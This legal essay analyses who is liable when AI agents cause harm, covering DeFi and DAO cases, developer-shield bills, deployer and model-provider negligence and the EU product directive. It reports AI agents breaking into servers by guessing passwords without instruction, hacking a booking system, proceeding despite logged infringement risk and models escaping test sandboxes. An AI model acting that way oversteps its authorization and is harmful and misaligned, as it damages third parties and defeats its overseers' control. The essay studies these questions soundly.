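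Failla dismissed the case in August 2023. In February 2025 the federal appeals court in New York upheld her dismissal of the securities claims. According to CryptoSlate, the court said it "defies logic" to hold the developers of smart contracts liable for a third party's misuse. It sent the state-law claims back to Failla, and the buyers rewrote them to accuse the defendants of aiding fraud, among other things. On March 2, 2026, Failla dismissed those claims too and did not allow the buyers to try again.

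Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators* (2026) explains the court's reasons. Aiding a fraud requires actual knowledge of it, but the buyers could point only to general warnings about scams on the exchange, none of which mentioned the tokens they had bought. It also requires substantial assistance, and "merely creating an environment where fraud could exist" did not qualify. The claim that Uniswap Labs had profited unfairly failed because the buyers did not allege that it had collected any fees in the relevant period, though the exchange's design allowed them. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) compares the reasoning to *Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court ruled for Twitter.

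This is a strong precedent for protocol authors, but another author could easily lack some of the facts that helped Uniswap Labs. If an agent protocol's author takes a cut of every job and has received four complaints about one named agent, a plaintiff could show the specific knowledge and income that Risley could not. Uniswap Labs also ran the website through which many people reached the exchange, and it had removed some tokens from that site. A better-informed plaintiff could have based a claim on that power to remove tokens by reporting a particular scam and then suing over sales made after the report.

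### When voters become partners

An author can also hand control to the users through a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that makes decisions by voting with crypto tokens, usually one vote for each token. This may protect the author but expose the voters to liability. Under American law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners even if they never meant to be, and a victim can collect the partnership's whole debt from any one of them.

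bZx, a program for lending and trading cryptocurrency, has tested this twice. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, moved it from their company to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki. Kistner had explained the plan to users beforehand. When regulators asked the founders to comply, there would be nothing they could do, because they would have given everything to the community.

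Three months after the move, a hacker tricked one of bZx's developers with a phishing email, obtained the keys to two versions of the program and stole about $55 million. Users who had lost about $1.7 million between them sued. In March 2023 Judge Larry Burns, in San Diego, allowed the suit to proceed. He reasoned that, on the facts the users alleged, the DAO was a partnership, and token holders were partners because they could vote on how to run the business and share its profits.

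The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sued the Ooki DAO in September 2022 for offering trades that only a registered firm may offer. It defined the DAO's members as the token holders who had voted. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, objected that the agency was making people responsible merely for voting, whatever they had voted for. Since the DAO had no office, the CFTC delivered the lawsuit through a chat box on the DAO's website and a post on its forum. Nobody defended the DAO in court. In June 2023 Judge William Orrick, in San Francisco, ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website, but he did not order any individual voter to pay.

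The third case concerned Lido, a DAO-run service that pools customers' ether and earns rewards for helping confirm transactions. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens, lost money and sued the DAO and four investment firms. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria, also in San Francisco, let the case continue against three of the firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, as alleged partners. He dismissed the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged that it did much more than buy tokens.

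None of these judges ruled after a trial, and they drew the line in different places. The CFTC counted voters, Burns counted holders with a right to vote, and Chhabria looked for a real part in running the business. Chhabria's test is the most sensible. Under a voting test, someone who votes to fix a security hole becomes a partner, while a larger holder who ignores the vote avoids liability.

In the bicycle case, the foundation's member companies vote on changes to the protocol, but a partnership claim against them would fail because they do not run a business together for profit and the foundation is a separate legal entity. Voters in a network who share a fee on every job would be more exposed. If there were 2,000 of them and one was a venture fund, the supplier would ask the fund for the whole $900,000 and leave it to recover what it could from the other voters.

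The supplier would still need to prove that the partnership had done something wrong. Partnership law determines who pays for the partnership's wrongs, but it does not make a stranger's break-in one of them. Voters can also protect themselves by registering the DAO as a limited liability company, which Wyoming has allowed since 2021. Members of such a company do not normally owe its debts.

### A shield for developers without control

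The *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would write the idea of control into law. It would protect a "non-controlling developer or provider", meaning one that "does not have the legal right or the unilateral and independent ability to control", start or carry out transactions in users' digital assets without somebody else's approval. Senators Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the bill on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate's banking committee.

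The bill would protect such a developer only from being treated as a money-transmitting business and from having to register as one. It would therefore address the offence on which the jury convicted Storm, but not money laundering or sanctions. It would not limit or expand intellectual property law, and it does not mention negligence or aiding and abetting. It would not affect the bicycle supplier's claim. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* mentions a second bipartisan bill, from February 2026, to protect developers from criminal prosecution.

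The word "unilateral" would matter a great deal in practice. A person who alone holds an upgrade key that can move users' money has control and gets no protection. If five friends split the key so that any three of them can use it, none of them can act alone, and each could claim the protection. A court would have to look at how the friends actually made decisions, because the number of signatures required doesn't show whether they are independent people who check each other or people who share an office.

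### Three authors of the same protocol

Suppose the protocol behind the break-in had one of three authors. The first published it three years ago and then left the project. The second still holds an upgrade key for software that every agent on the network runs, and takes 1% of each payment. The third is a foundation that keeps the main registry of agents and charges each agent's owner $50 a year for a listing.

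| Power | Author who left | Holder of the upgrade key | Foundation with the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the code | No | Yes, for everyone at once | Only by publishing a new version |
| Exclude an agent | No | Yes, through an update | Yes, from the registry |
| Halt the system | No | Yes | No |
| Set fees | No | Yes, on every job | Only for listings |
| Run the usual entry page | No | No | Yes |

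An American court is unlikely to hold the author who left liable on this ground. She supervises nobody, earns nothing and might never learn of the break-in. A Dutch court might ask why she never built a way to stop a dangerous agent, but the case against Pertsev was stronger because he stayed and kept developing the program while thieves used it. Her position would be weaker if she had left the week the first reports of break-ins arrived. Leaving also does not settle whether the protocol was carelessly designed when she published it.

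The key holder has nearly everything a copyright plaintiff would look for, since an update could stop every agent on the network from guessing passwords and the 1% fee comes out of harmful jobs as well as others. Outside copyright, the supplier would need to show more than the key holder's control over the network, because nobody knew about the break-in until it was over. Its best evidence would be earlier break-ins. If six other companies had reported the same kind of attack since the spring, and the key holder had sent out two updates in that time, neither of them about security, a court might well find that the key holder should have acted.

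The foundation falls in between. Removing an agent from the registry keeps new customers from finding it, but does not stop jobs already under way, and the agent's owner can list it elsewhere. The flat listing fee would probably not satisfy copyright's financial requirement. Slow voting would be the foundation's weak point. If its members meet every three months and a plainly dangerous agent stays listed until the next meeting, the supplier will ask why the staff could not suspend the listing in the meantime. A member company that voted to keep the agent because it was a good customer would also have to explain its own conduct.

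### Should giving up control be an excuse?

A duty to stop harm makes sense only for people who can stop it, and De Boer's objection is strongest on this point. Without some limit, a programmer who published a protocol at 25 could still face claims at 70 over code that nobody has been able to change for decades.

Users can also benefit when an author gives up a key, because nobody can steal a key that no longer exists or force anyone to use it. In the bZx theft, the hacker emptied the two versions whose keys a developer still held, but the Ethereum version, which the founders had already handed to the DAO, survived. A court that always treated giving up control as a trick would punish people for a sound security decision.

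The argument against accepting lack of control as an excuse is that giving up control is itself an act, and its results are often easy to foresee. A driver who cuts the brake cable at the top of a hill cannot later use brake failure as an excuse. Kistner had told users that he wanted to be unable to do anything when regulators called. If the law accepts this excuse, founders benefit from giving up control as early as possible, as file-sharing companies had already learned, and victims have nobody to sue.

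Courts can accept much of both arguments by judging the handover separately from the years after it. Once an author has given up the power, they should not be liable for failing to use it. But a court should be free to examine the decision to give it up, including what harm the author knew about by then and whether a limited way of stopping abuse was feasible. On that approach, Tornado Cash's 2020 ceremony looks more defensible than the founders' later conduct. In 2022, almost $450 million went into Tornado Cash after the theft from the game Axie Infinity. The founders were still improving the website and the relayer system at the time and could have changed either one.

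One limited way to stop abuse might be to let any five of nine independent people pause the network for at most 48 hours. A pause would not have saved the supplier's ordering system, which failed before anyone knew about the break-in, but it could contain an attack that lasted several days. Victims could also sue the nine for pausing too late or for stopping thousands of legitimate jobs by mistake, so few sensible people would volunteer unless the law limited their liability.

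## When the one who acts is an AI agent: deployers and the agent itself

Every claim of secondary liability, whether against the key holder, the foundation or a volunteer, requires that someone else committed a direct wrong. Napster's users did so by infringing copyright, but in the bicycle case two AI agents broke into the server, and nobody had told them to.

A defence lawyer could build an argument on that difference:

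1. Secondary liability is liability for somebody else's wrong, so somebody else must have committed one.
2. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organization such as a company, can commit a legal wrong. Many wrongs also require a state of mind, such as intent.
3. An AI agent is not a legal person.
4. So when an agent does harm that no person intended or ordered, nobody further up the chain is secondarily liable.

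The Supreme Court's opinion in *Taamneh* supports the first step by requiring culpable participation "in another's wrongdoing" (quoted in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*). The third step is also correct for now. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) states that no AI system has legal personhood, and Mukherjee and Chang cite statutes in Idaho and Utah that forbid it.

The supplier's claim is even harder to prove when the law requires a particular state of mind. One federal law against computer break-ins covers whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Mukherjee and Chang argue that software cannot have that intent, and the people in the bicycle case intended only to get a price list. They also describe how each person behind an agent could escape a copyright claim. The user's request is too general to count as copying, and the user neither knows of a particular infringement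 nor can supervise steps the agent takes out of sight. The developer can point to lawful uses, as Sony did.

The argument would even help the volunteer who ignored the supplier's email, because aiding and abetting requires a wrong to aid. It would also reward deployers for giving their agents as little direction as possible. A court could answer it by treating the agent's act as the deployer's own, holding people liable for their own carelessness, or using the agent's records as evidence of human fault. A legislature could make the agent itself liable.

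### When the agent's act counts as the deployer's

Current law on employers' liability does not fit the bicycle firm, even though its agent was doing an employee's job. Employers have to pay for their employees' wrongs even if they were careful themselves. But the Restatement of Agency, a companion to the Restatement of Torts, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and software cannot consent. Employers' liability also depends on a wrong by the employee, which raises the original problem of whether software can commit one. A court could avoid both difficulties by adopting a modest new rule that makes the firm liable if the act would have been a wrong had a human employee done it.

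Treating the agent as a tool is simpler. If someone smashes a window with a hammer, that person is the only wrongdoer. But people who use tools are normally liable only if they intended the harm or were careless. If the head flies off a hammer that looked sound and hits a passer-by, calling the hammer a tool doesn't prove that its owner was at fault. The bicycle firm would say it is in the same position.

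Criminal law also has a doctrine of the "innocent agent". A thief who gets a small child to fetch a stranger's bag is guilty of theft, although the child is not. In the same way, a deployer who sends an AI agent to break into a server is still guilty of the break-in. Mukherjee and Chang draw on this doctrine, which works well for deliberate misuse. It does not help in the supplier's case, because it requires a guilty person behind the innocent agent.

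The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its own AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused a refund.

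Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called that "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The ruling is well known, but it gives limited support to employer-style liability. Rivers held Air Canada liable for its own failure to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, not for a wrong by the chatbot. The chatbot was also part of Air Canada's website, whereas the agents that broke into the supplier's server belonged to people the bicycle firm had never heard of.

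California has banned the argument that Rivers rejected. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law is a precaution, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reports no example of a defendant succeeding with that defence.

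Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill because they feared courts would use it to exclude any evidence about how an AI behaved. Lawmakers clarified the text in September 2025. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and point to the fault of "any other person or entity".

AB 316 probably does not defeat the missing-wrongdoer argument, because a lawyer for the protocol foundation could make it without claiming that the AI caused the harm by itself. The lawyer would argue that secondary liability requires a wrong by another person and that the supplier has not proved one. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims.

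The law would be more useful against the bicycle firm, which could not simply blame the agents. But the firm could still argue it had no reason to expect a break-in. It might also deny that it "used" the two hired agents, since nobody at the firm picked them and the statute does not define the word.

### Carelessness needs no second wrongdoer

The law professors Mark McKenna, Laura Heymann and Alfred Yen think copyright courts have put too much weight on whether liability is secondary. McKenna presented their argument in a 2026 conference talk, which Tushnet summarizes in *IPSC Breakout Session 1 Copyright Secondary Liability*.

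Ordinary tort law, they say, rarely makes anyone pay for somebody else's wrong. The main exception is a close general relationship such as employment. Otherwise, people pay for what they contributed. Someone who holds a victim down while a friend throws the punches has also committed battery. A landlord who carelessly exposes tenants to an attacker has only been negligent, and so owes them compensation but not punitive damages, even if the attacker acted deliberately.

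Early copyright cases followed the same logic. They concerned people who each carried out part of an infringement, which courts began to call contributory infringement. Later courts used the label to hold one party liable for another's conduct. The three professors want courts to return to examining the defendant's own conduct. A defendant who joined in closely enough would be an infringer, while one who carelessly exposed the copyright owner to infringement would be liable for negligence, which carries smaller damages.

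This is only a proposal for copyright owners, and *Cox* makes it harder to adopt, but it describes existing law for the bicycle supplier. If a farmer leaves a gate open and the cows flatten a neighbor's wheat, the neighbor can sue the farmer without showing that a cow committed a wrong. The supplier can likewise sue for negligence without claiming that anybody is secondarily liable, which is the best answer to the missing-wrongdoer argument.

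The supplier would still have to prove that the firm was careless. The firm's owner could have added a sentence telling the agent to use only public pages, or set it to ask before hiring anyone. Either precaution would have taken almost no effort. The owner would answer that nobody tells a human assistant not to break into suppliers' premises, and that a bicycle-parts dealer cannot be expected to know how agents go wrong. On the facts so far, a jury could reasonably side with either party.

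Earlier trouble with the agent would change that. In a California case that Just Security discusses, Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbor. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents, and several people had warned her. A jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, among other crimes. That was a criminal case, but repeated warnings matter in negligence too. If the firm's agent had guessed its way past two login pages in the spring and the owner had kept using it unchanged, the supplier would have a strong claim.

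Mukherjee and Chang doubt that negligence can cover this much, because an agent's independence lets everyone say that the harm was unforeseeable. Herbosch (2025) disagrees in *Liability for AI Agents*, arguing that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and that tort law needs only targeted changes. He points out that courts have long dealt with uncertain causes, for example when nobody can be sure whether better treatment would have saved a patient.

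Herbosch has the better argument about foreseeability. Negligence law usually requires a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, not exactly how an accident will happen. A deployer need only foresee that an agent with a deadline and no limits might enter a system it has no permission to use, not which password it will guess. Each publicized break-in by an agent also makes the next one easier to foresee.

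### Reading human fault in an agent's records

When fault is hard to trace, blame tends to fall on the nearest human. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. In an agent network, the nearest human may be a deployer who only typed a request.

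Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look further back. Their "operational agency" does not make an agent a legal person. It uses the agent's design and behavior as evidence about the people who built and deployed it:

- The goals that people gave the system are evidence of what they intended.
- The system's own predictions, such as risk warnings in its logs, are evidence of what they should have foreseen.
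- The safeguards they built or left out are evidence of how careful they were.

Mukherjee and Chang apply this to their example of an agent that launches others to copy protected material for a market report. They suppose that the developer set the agent to gather data as fast as possible and ranked legal checks lower. The agent logs a high probability of infringement but goes ahead anyway, and its only safeguard is a short list of pirate sites. Mukherjee and Chang draw a diagram with arrows between the people and agents, and rate each arrow heavy, moderate or light. They rate the developer's arrow heavy. They rate the user's light, partly because the system never revealed that it had launched more agents.

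The ratings depend on judgment, and the method does not establish causation. But courts are familiar with the kind of evidence behind the ratings. Judges in product cases have long allowed victims to use a manufacturer's internal risk reports against it.

Unlike such a report, an agent's log may have had no human reader. A warning in the log may show that somebody should have been checking, but it does not show that anybody knew. Operational agency is therefore more useful for proving negligence than for proving the intent that *Cox* requires. The exception is a goal that a person wrote down. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a developer who designs a system's reward to get around copyright protections, which would be direct evidence of intent.

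In the bicycle case, suppose the freelancer had given the hired agent a standing instruction never to come back without the data. According to its log, the agent found a login page, classed it as restricted and started trying common passwords. A court could reasonably call the freelancer's instruction reckless. But if the foreign software company's agent kept no log, the freelancer would look worse than the company merely for having kept records.

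A court can correct for that by drawing conclusions from the missing evidence. Rivers did this in the Air Canada case when he assumed that the fare evidence the airline failed to provide would not have helped its case. It is harder to hold the model provider liable this way because its model ran on other people's computers, so it never received the logs and could not act on them.

### Giving the agent its own money to lose

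The most radical answer is to make the agent itself liable. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with someone who lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent launches 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's wifi. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to use that wifi.

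Arbel and colleagues want the law to trace every agent to a human, but they do not think that would be enough. The human may be dead, penniless or abroad, and even a careful one cannot watch every step the agent takes. They compare a law that punishes only deployers to one that could hold Walmart liable when an employee commits murder but could never punish the employee.

One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that identifiable humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. Each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate linking the act to the company and so to its owners. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the AI systems in charge would have a reason to avoid owing damages. A-corps that let badly behaved agents spend company money would eventually go broke.

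None of this requires AI to be conscious. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) makes the same point about limited legal status for AI, since companies and states can act in law without having experiences. Existing law may already allow something similar. Law professor Shawn Bayern argues that a limited liability company's operating agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's decisions, so that software in practice directs the company.

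Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, would ban businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly be useful for crime. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", but the European Commission did not adopt the idea.

The practical objection is that the agent's account may be nearly empty. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims could be left pursuing AI defendants with no assets while the people who profit escape liability. If the two hired agents were A-corps, one holding $3,000 and the other $40,000, the supplier would recover less than 5% of its loss. The threat of damages would also be a weak deterrent, because an A-corp with $3,000 can lose no more than that, whether it does $10,000 of harm or $900,000. Compulsory insurance could help with the first problem, the unrecovered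 loss.

Copying also makes agents harder to deter, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, punishing Anna does not deter Betty, and Anna may confess to Betty's crimes. Similarly, one copy of an agent could do the risky work while another copy with the same goal holds the money. Arbel and colleagues reply that penalties must reach every agent that shares the goal. They expect such agents to gather in the same A-corp, because none of them would trust its money to an agent with different goals. But agents with the same goal could still spread themselves across 50 A-corps, and a court would then have to work out which of those A-corps shared a goal.

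The third worry is that owners would hide behind the company. Under AB 316, a defendant in California can point to the fault of another "person or entity", and today an AI agent is neither. If the agent became a company, its owner could blame that company. Arbel and colleagues would still hold owners responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) accepts company forms for AI only if limits on liability are transparent and follow the rules for other companies. Those rules let a court disregard a company that its owner uses as a front for fraud.

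Roman law handled a similar problem better. Enslaved people were not legal persons, but a master could give them a fund to trade with. As Mukherjee and Chang explain, creditors could claim against the master up to the value of the fund, or for the whole debt if the master had ordered the deal. An A-corp should likewise add a defendant while leaving its owner liable for decisions the owner made.

### Who answers for an agent that another agent hired

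The bicycle firm's agent hired two other agents, which broke in, so the supplier has to show why the firm should be liable for what they did. The closest guide is how the law treats people who work for others.

| If the hired agent is like | When the bicycle firm pays | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| An employee | For wrongs in the course of the work, even if the firm was careful | Poorly, because the firm did not control how the agent worked |
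| An independent contractor | Mainly if the firm authorized the wrong or was careless in choosing or supervising | Well, because the agent did one job for a fee with its own tools |
| A sub-agent | It depends on how much control the firm had | Partly, because the firm's agent passed on some of its own job |

A sub-agent is someone an agent appoints, with permission, to do part of the agent's job, such as a colleague whom a property manager asks to negotiate a lease. This status matters most for contracts, because a sub-agent can commit the original client to a deal. It does not by itself make the client liable for the sub-agent's torts.

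The firm's position would be much worse if its own agent, or copies that it launched, had broken in. Under the Restatement, an employer is not liable for what an employee does in an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer's. But an employee who breaks into a server to finish the employer's price comparison is still serving the employer's purpose. A court that treated agents like employees would probably hold the firm liable.

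The firm would probably be liable for a break-in by copies of its own agent, but probably not for the same break-in by agents it hired from others. That difference gives deployers a reason to hand risky steps to somebody else's agent. In the H. L. Green copyright case, however, the department store could not escape liability by calling the record seller an independent contractor. Other courts look at how much control the hirer had, whatever the contract calls the relationship. A deployer that dictated each step to a hired agent would lose the benefit of the contractor rule.

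The contractor rule also leaves the firm liable for choosing carelessly, and here its own agent made the choice. Suppose the registry showed nine complaints about the freelancer's agent, and the firm's agent processed all nine but hired it anyway because it was 30 cents cheaper. If a human purchasing manager had done that, the law would treat the manager's knowledge as the firm's. Courts should treat the AI agent's knowledge the same way, because the firm benefits from having its agent read the reviews.

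The owners of the hired agents are better defendants. They chose the model, wrote the instructions and earned the fees, and each put an agent on the market for strangers to use. A court that compares agents to employees should treat each hired agent as its own owner's employee. The difficulty is collecting the money, since the freelancer may not have $900,000 and the software company is abroad, where an American judgment may be hard to enforce.

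Some victims will therefore want the first deployer to be liable for harm caused anywhere in the chain. It started the job, it wanted the result, and it is often the only party a victim can find. But the bicycle firm could not see what happened after its first handoff, and this liability would put it out of business because of somebody else's badly built agent. A fairer rule would make the first deployer liable for a hired agent only if it was careless or could not identify the agent's owner. Firms would then have a reason to hire only agents with traceable owners, and an honest firm could comply by changing one setting.

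### When the deployer is dead or unknown

Suppose the freelancer died, and the agent kept taking jobs and paying for computing time from a cryptocurrency wallet. The supplier could claim against the freelancer's estate for carelessness before death, such as launching an agent with no end date and no way for anyone else to stop it. Holding the estate liable as an employer would be harder, because a principal's death normally ends an agent's authority, and heirs who have never heard of the AI agent did not launch it. If the heirs find the wallet and keep collecting the fees, they become deployers.

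The wallet may hold enough to pay part of the claim. But if nobody has its secret key, the money will stay there even if a court orders payment.

An unknown deployer may be out of reach. The supplier could sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to make the registry and the gateway hand over their records, but this helps only if somebody recorded a real name. The A-corp certificate would solve this for agents that have one, but a person planning fraud would not apply for one. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would fall short, so they would require the certificate and enforce this at chokepoints such as access to computing power and to American markets. Checks on computing power would work well at a large data center but badly on a network of home graphics cards, where an ownerless agent would most likely run.

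The supplier could still warn the gateway. If the gateway then keeps sending the agent work, the gateway is itself careless, whether or not anyone finds the deployer. The supplier would bear its losses from before the warning.

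## Reasonable care and defective products: the model providers

The supplier may have the best chance of collecting $900,000 from the model provider, which probably has more money than anyone else behind the break-in. The supplier could sue for negligence, arguing that the provider was careless, or for product liability, arguing that the model was defective. Neither claim requires anyone else to have done something wrong.

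### What the supplier must prove in negligence

The supplier must first show that the provider owed it a duty of care. People generally owe strangers a duty not to injure them or damage their property through carelessness. American courts are much less willing to recognize a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019 because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property.

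The model provider would rely on that decision. If the agents ruined the supplier's server, the lost orders resulted from property damage. If they only scrambled its data, the provider would deny that they had damaged any property. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance cases, about whether lost data counts as property damage.

The plaintiff must next prove breach, meaning that the provider failed to take the care a reasonable developer would have taken. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the plaintiff would have to find that failure in the provider's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is. Test results would be the best evidence. Suppose the model tried to get past a login page in 40 of the 1,000 office tasks the provider gave it before release. If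 another week of training would have cut that to four, and the provider skipped it, the supplier has a good case. A provider that never ran such a test shouldn't be better off, at least if it advertised the model for use in agents.

The supplier may not need to know what happened inside the model to prove fault. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. The inference is weaker against a model provider, which can argue that the freelancer's instructions caused the break-in.

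The harm must also have been foreseeable. As with deployers, it is usually enough to foresee the general kind of harm. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain that the details are hard to predict because the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, changes them as it learns more and may recruit other agents. A provider that sells a model for this purpose should foresee that some of the means will be unlawful.

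Finally, the provider might argue that an intervening act, meaning another person's later act, typically a deliberate crime, broke the link between the provider's carelessness and the harm. The law blog barnoldlaw (2024) warns that courts may refuse to hold a developer liable for enabling even foreseeable misuse by others, and that states may disagree about this, as they do about guns.

However, nobody in the bicycle case chose to commit a crime. The freelancer may have written careless instructions, but a provider should expect some carelessness from its users, and courts are less willing to treat carelessness than deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation. The agents' decision to break in shouldn't count as an intervening act either, because the model was built to choose the next step. A car maker likewise cannot call its own car's brakes an intervening cause. California's AB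 316 already bars a similar argument.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their companies' test environments, reached the open internet and got into other organizations' systems without any human telling them to, as Stan (2026) recounts in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* More than a dozen state attorneys general have since asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios expects them to look at consumer-protection, privacy and computer-crime laws.

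A computer-crime case would be difficult because federal hacking law requires intent. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Weil's warning is more persuasive about crimes than about negligence. A laboratory that builds a sealed test environment has foreseen that the model might do damage outside it. The victim would argue about whether the seal was good enough, which is an ordinary negligence question. These lawsuits would also be simpler than the bicycle supplier's, because each laboratory had both trained the model and was running it, with no freelancer or foreign software company to blame.

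A smaller incident resembles the bicycle case more closely. An Australian asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class. The request was innocent, and the user was not a researcher testing a dangerous model. After this and the laboratory incidents, a provider that releases a model for agents will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to break into a stranger's computer.

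### Defects, warnings and component parts

Under American law, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. A manufacturing flaw makes one item differ from the rest, like a cracked bottle. Such flaws are rare in software because every copy is the same. To prove a design defect, victims in many states must show that a safer design was feasible, the same test that some lawyers wanted for the video recorder.

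A warning defect is easier to prove but less useful to the supplier. The provider could have warned that the model sometimes tries to get around access controls when it cannot finish a job. The people who downloaded the model might have read the warning, but the bicycle firm's owner would not have, because he didn't know which model the hired agents used, and the supplier had never heard of any of them.

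Courts have not settled whether a model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose son had killed himself bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies. The judge treated the company's app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. That reasoning would help the supplier, whose complaint is about what the agents did, not what they said. Still, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful.

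The provider's best defense to a product liability claim may be the rule on component parts. Under the Restatement of Torts, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective. Otherwise, it is liable only if it took a substantial part in building the component into the final product and that work made the product defective. For example, the maker of a sound valve is not liable when a boiler company fits it to a boiler that runs too hot. The boiler company chose the valve and knows the boiler, and it would be wasteful for the valve maker to study every boiler on the market.

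The component rule is sensible if somebody designs the whole machine before selling it. In the bicycle case, the "machine" consisted of the firm's agent, two hired agents, a model and some home graphics cards. The firm's agent put it together after the owner had gone home, and it existed for a few hours. Reed and colleagues point out that a risk can come from the way technologies interact and appear only in use, and that companies in an AI supply chain often don't share what they know about risks. Every supplier might honestly say that its own part worked, and the component rule would then pass responsibility to the assembler, which in this case is a piece of software.

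A 2019 decision of the U.S. Supreme Court offers a way round this. Manufacturers had sold the Navy equipment, such as pumps and turbines, that needed asbestos parts to work, which the Navy added later. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn of the danger if its product requires a part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the part is likely to make the combination dangerous, and it has no reason to think that users will realize this. The decision covers only maritime law. But a model provider also knows that its model cannot act on anything until someone connects it to tools. A court could reasonably ask whether the model was safe to combine with predictable kinds of tools and agents, even though nobody could have listed them all in advance.

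### The EU's new rules on defective products

European law already comes close to this. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that first reach the EU market, or first go into commercial use there, from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so a victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

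The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It does not treat information as a product, and it counts "the mere source code of software" as information. A foundation that only publishes a protocol's specification is therefore probably safe from product liability. The provider of an open-weight model might argue that a file of numbers is also only information, but this argument seems weak because those numbers determine what the model does.

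A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the product may change as it learns, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. An agent that becomes dangerous whenever it hires a partner that misbehaves could therefore be defective itself. Its maker does not become liable for the partner's defects merely by making the connection possible. This rule is better for agent networks than the American one because a court can examine how an agent handles unfamiliar agents without making its maker responsible for all of them.

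The rules on evidence may matter even more. Suppose a household agent wipes a retired teacher's computer and destroys 20 years of family photographs. She sues the agent's maker:

1. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
2. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also does so if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use.
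3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her loss if such defects typically cause losses of that kind.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The maker may rebut each presumption. It may also have little to disclose. If its model is open-weight, it cannot hand over logs it never received, so the teacher would need the fourth step.

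Manufacturers also remain responsible for longer. They can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but this defence fails if they still controlled the software that caused the defect or could have prevented it with a safety update. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and no contract can exclude that liability. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. A distributor can become liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

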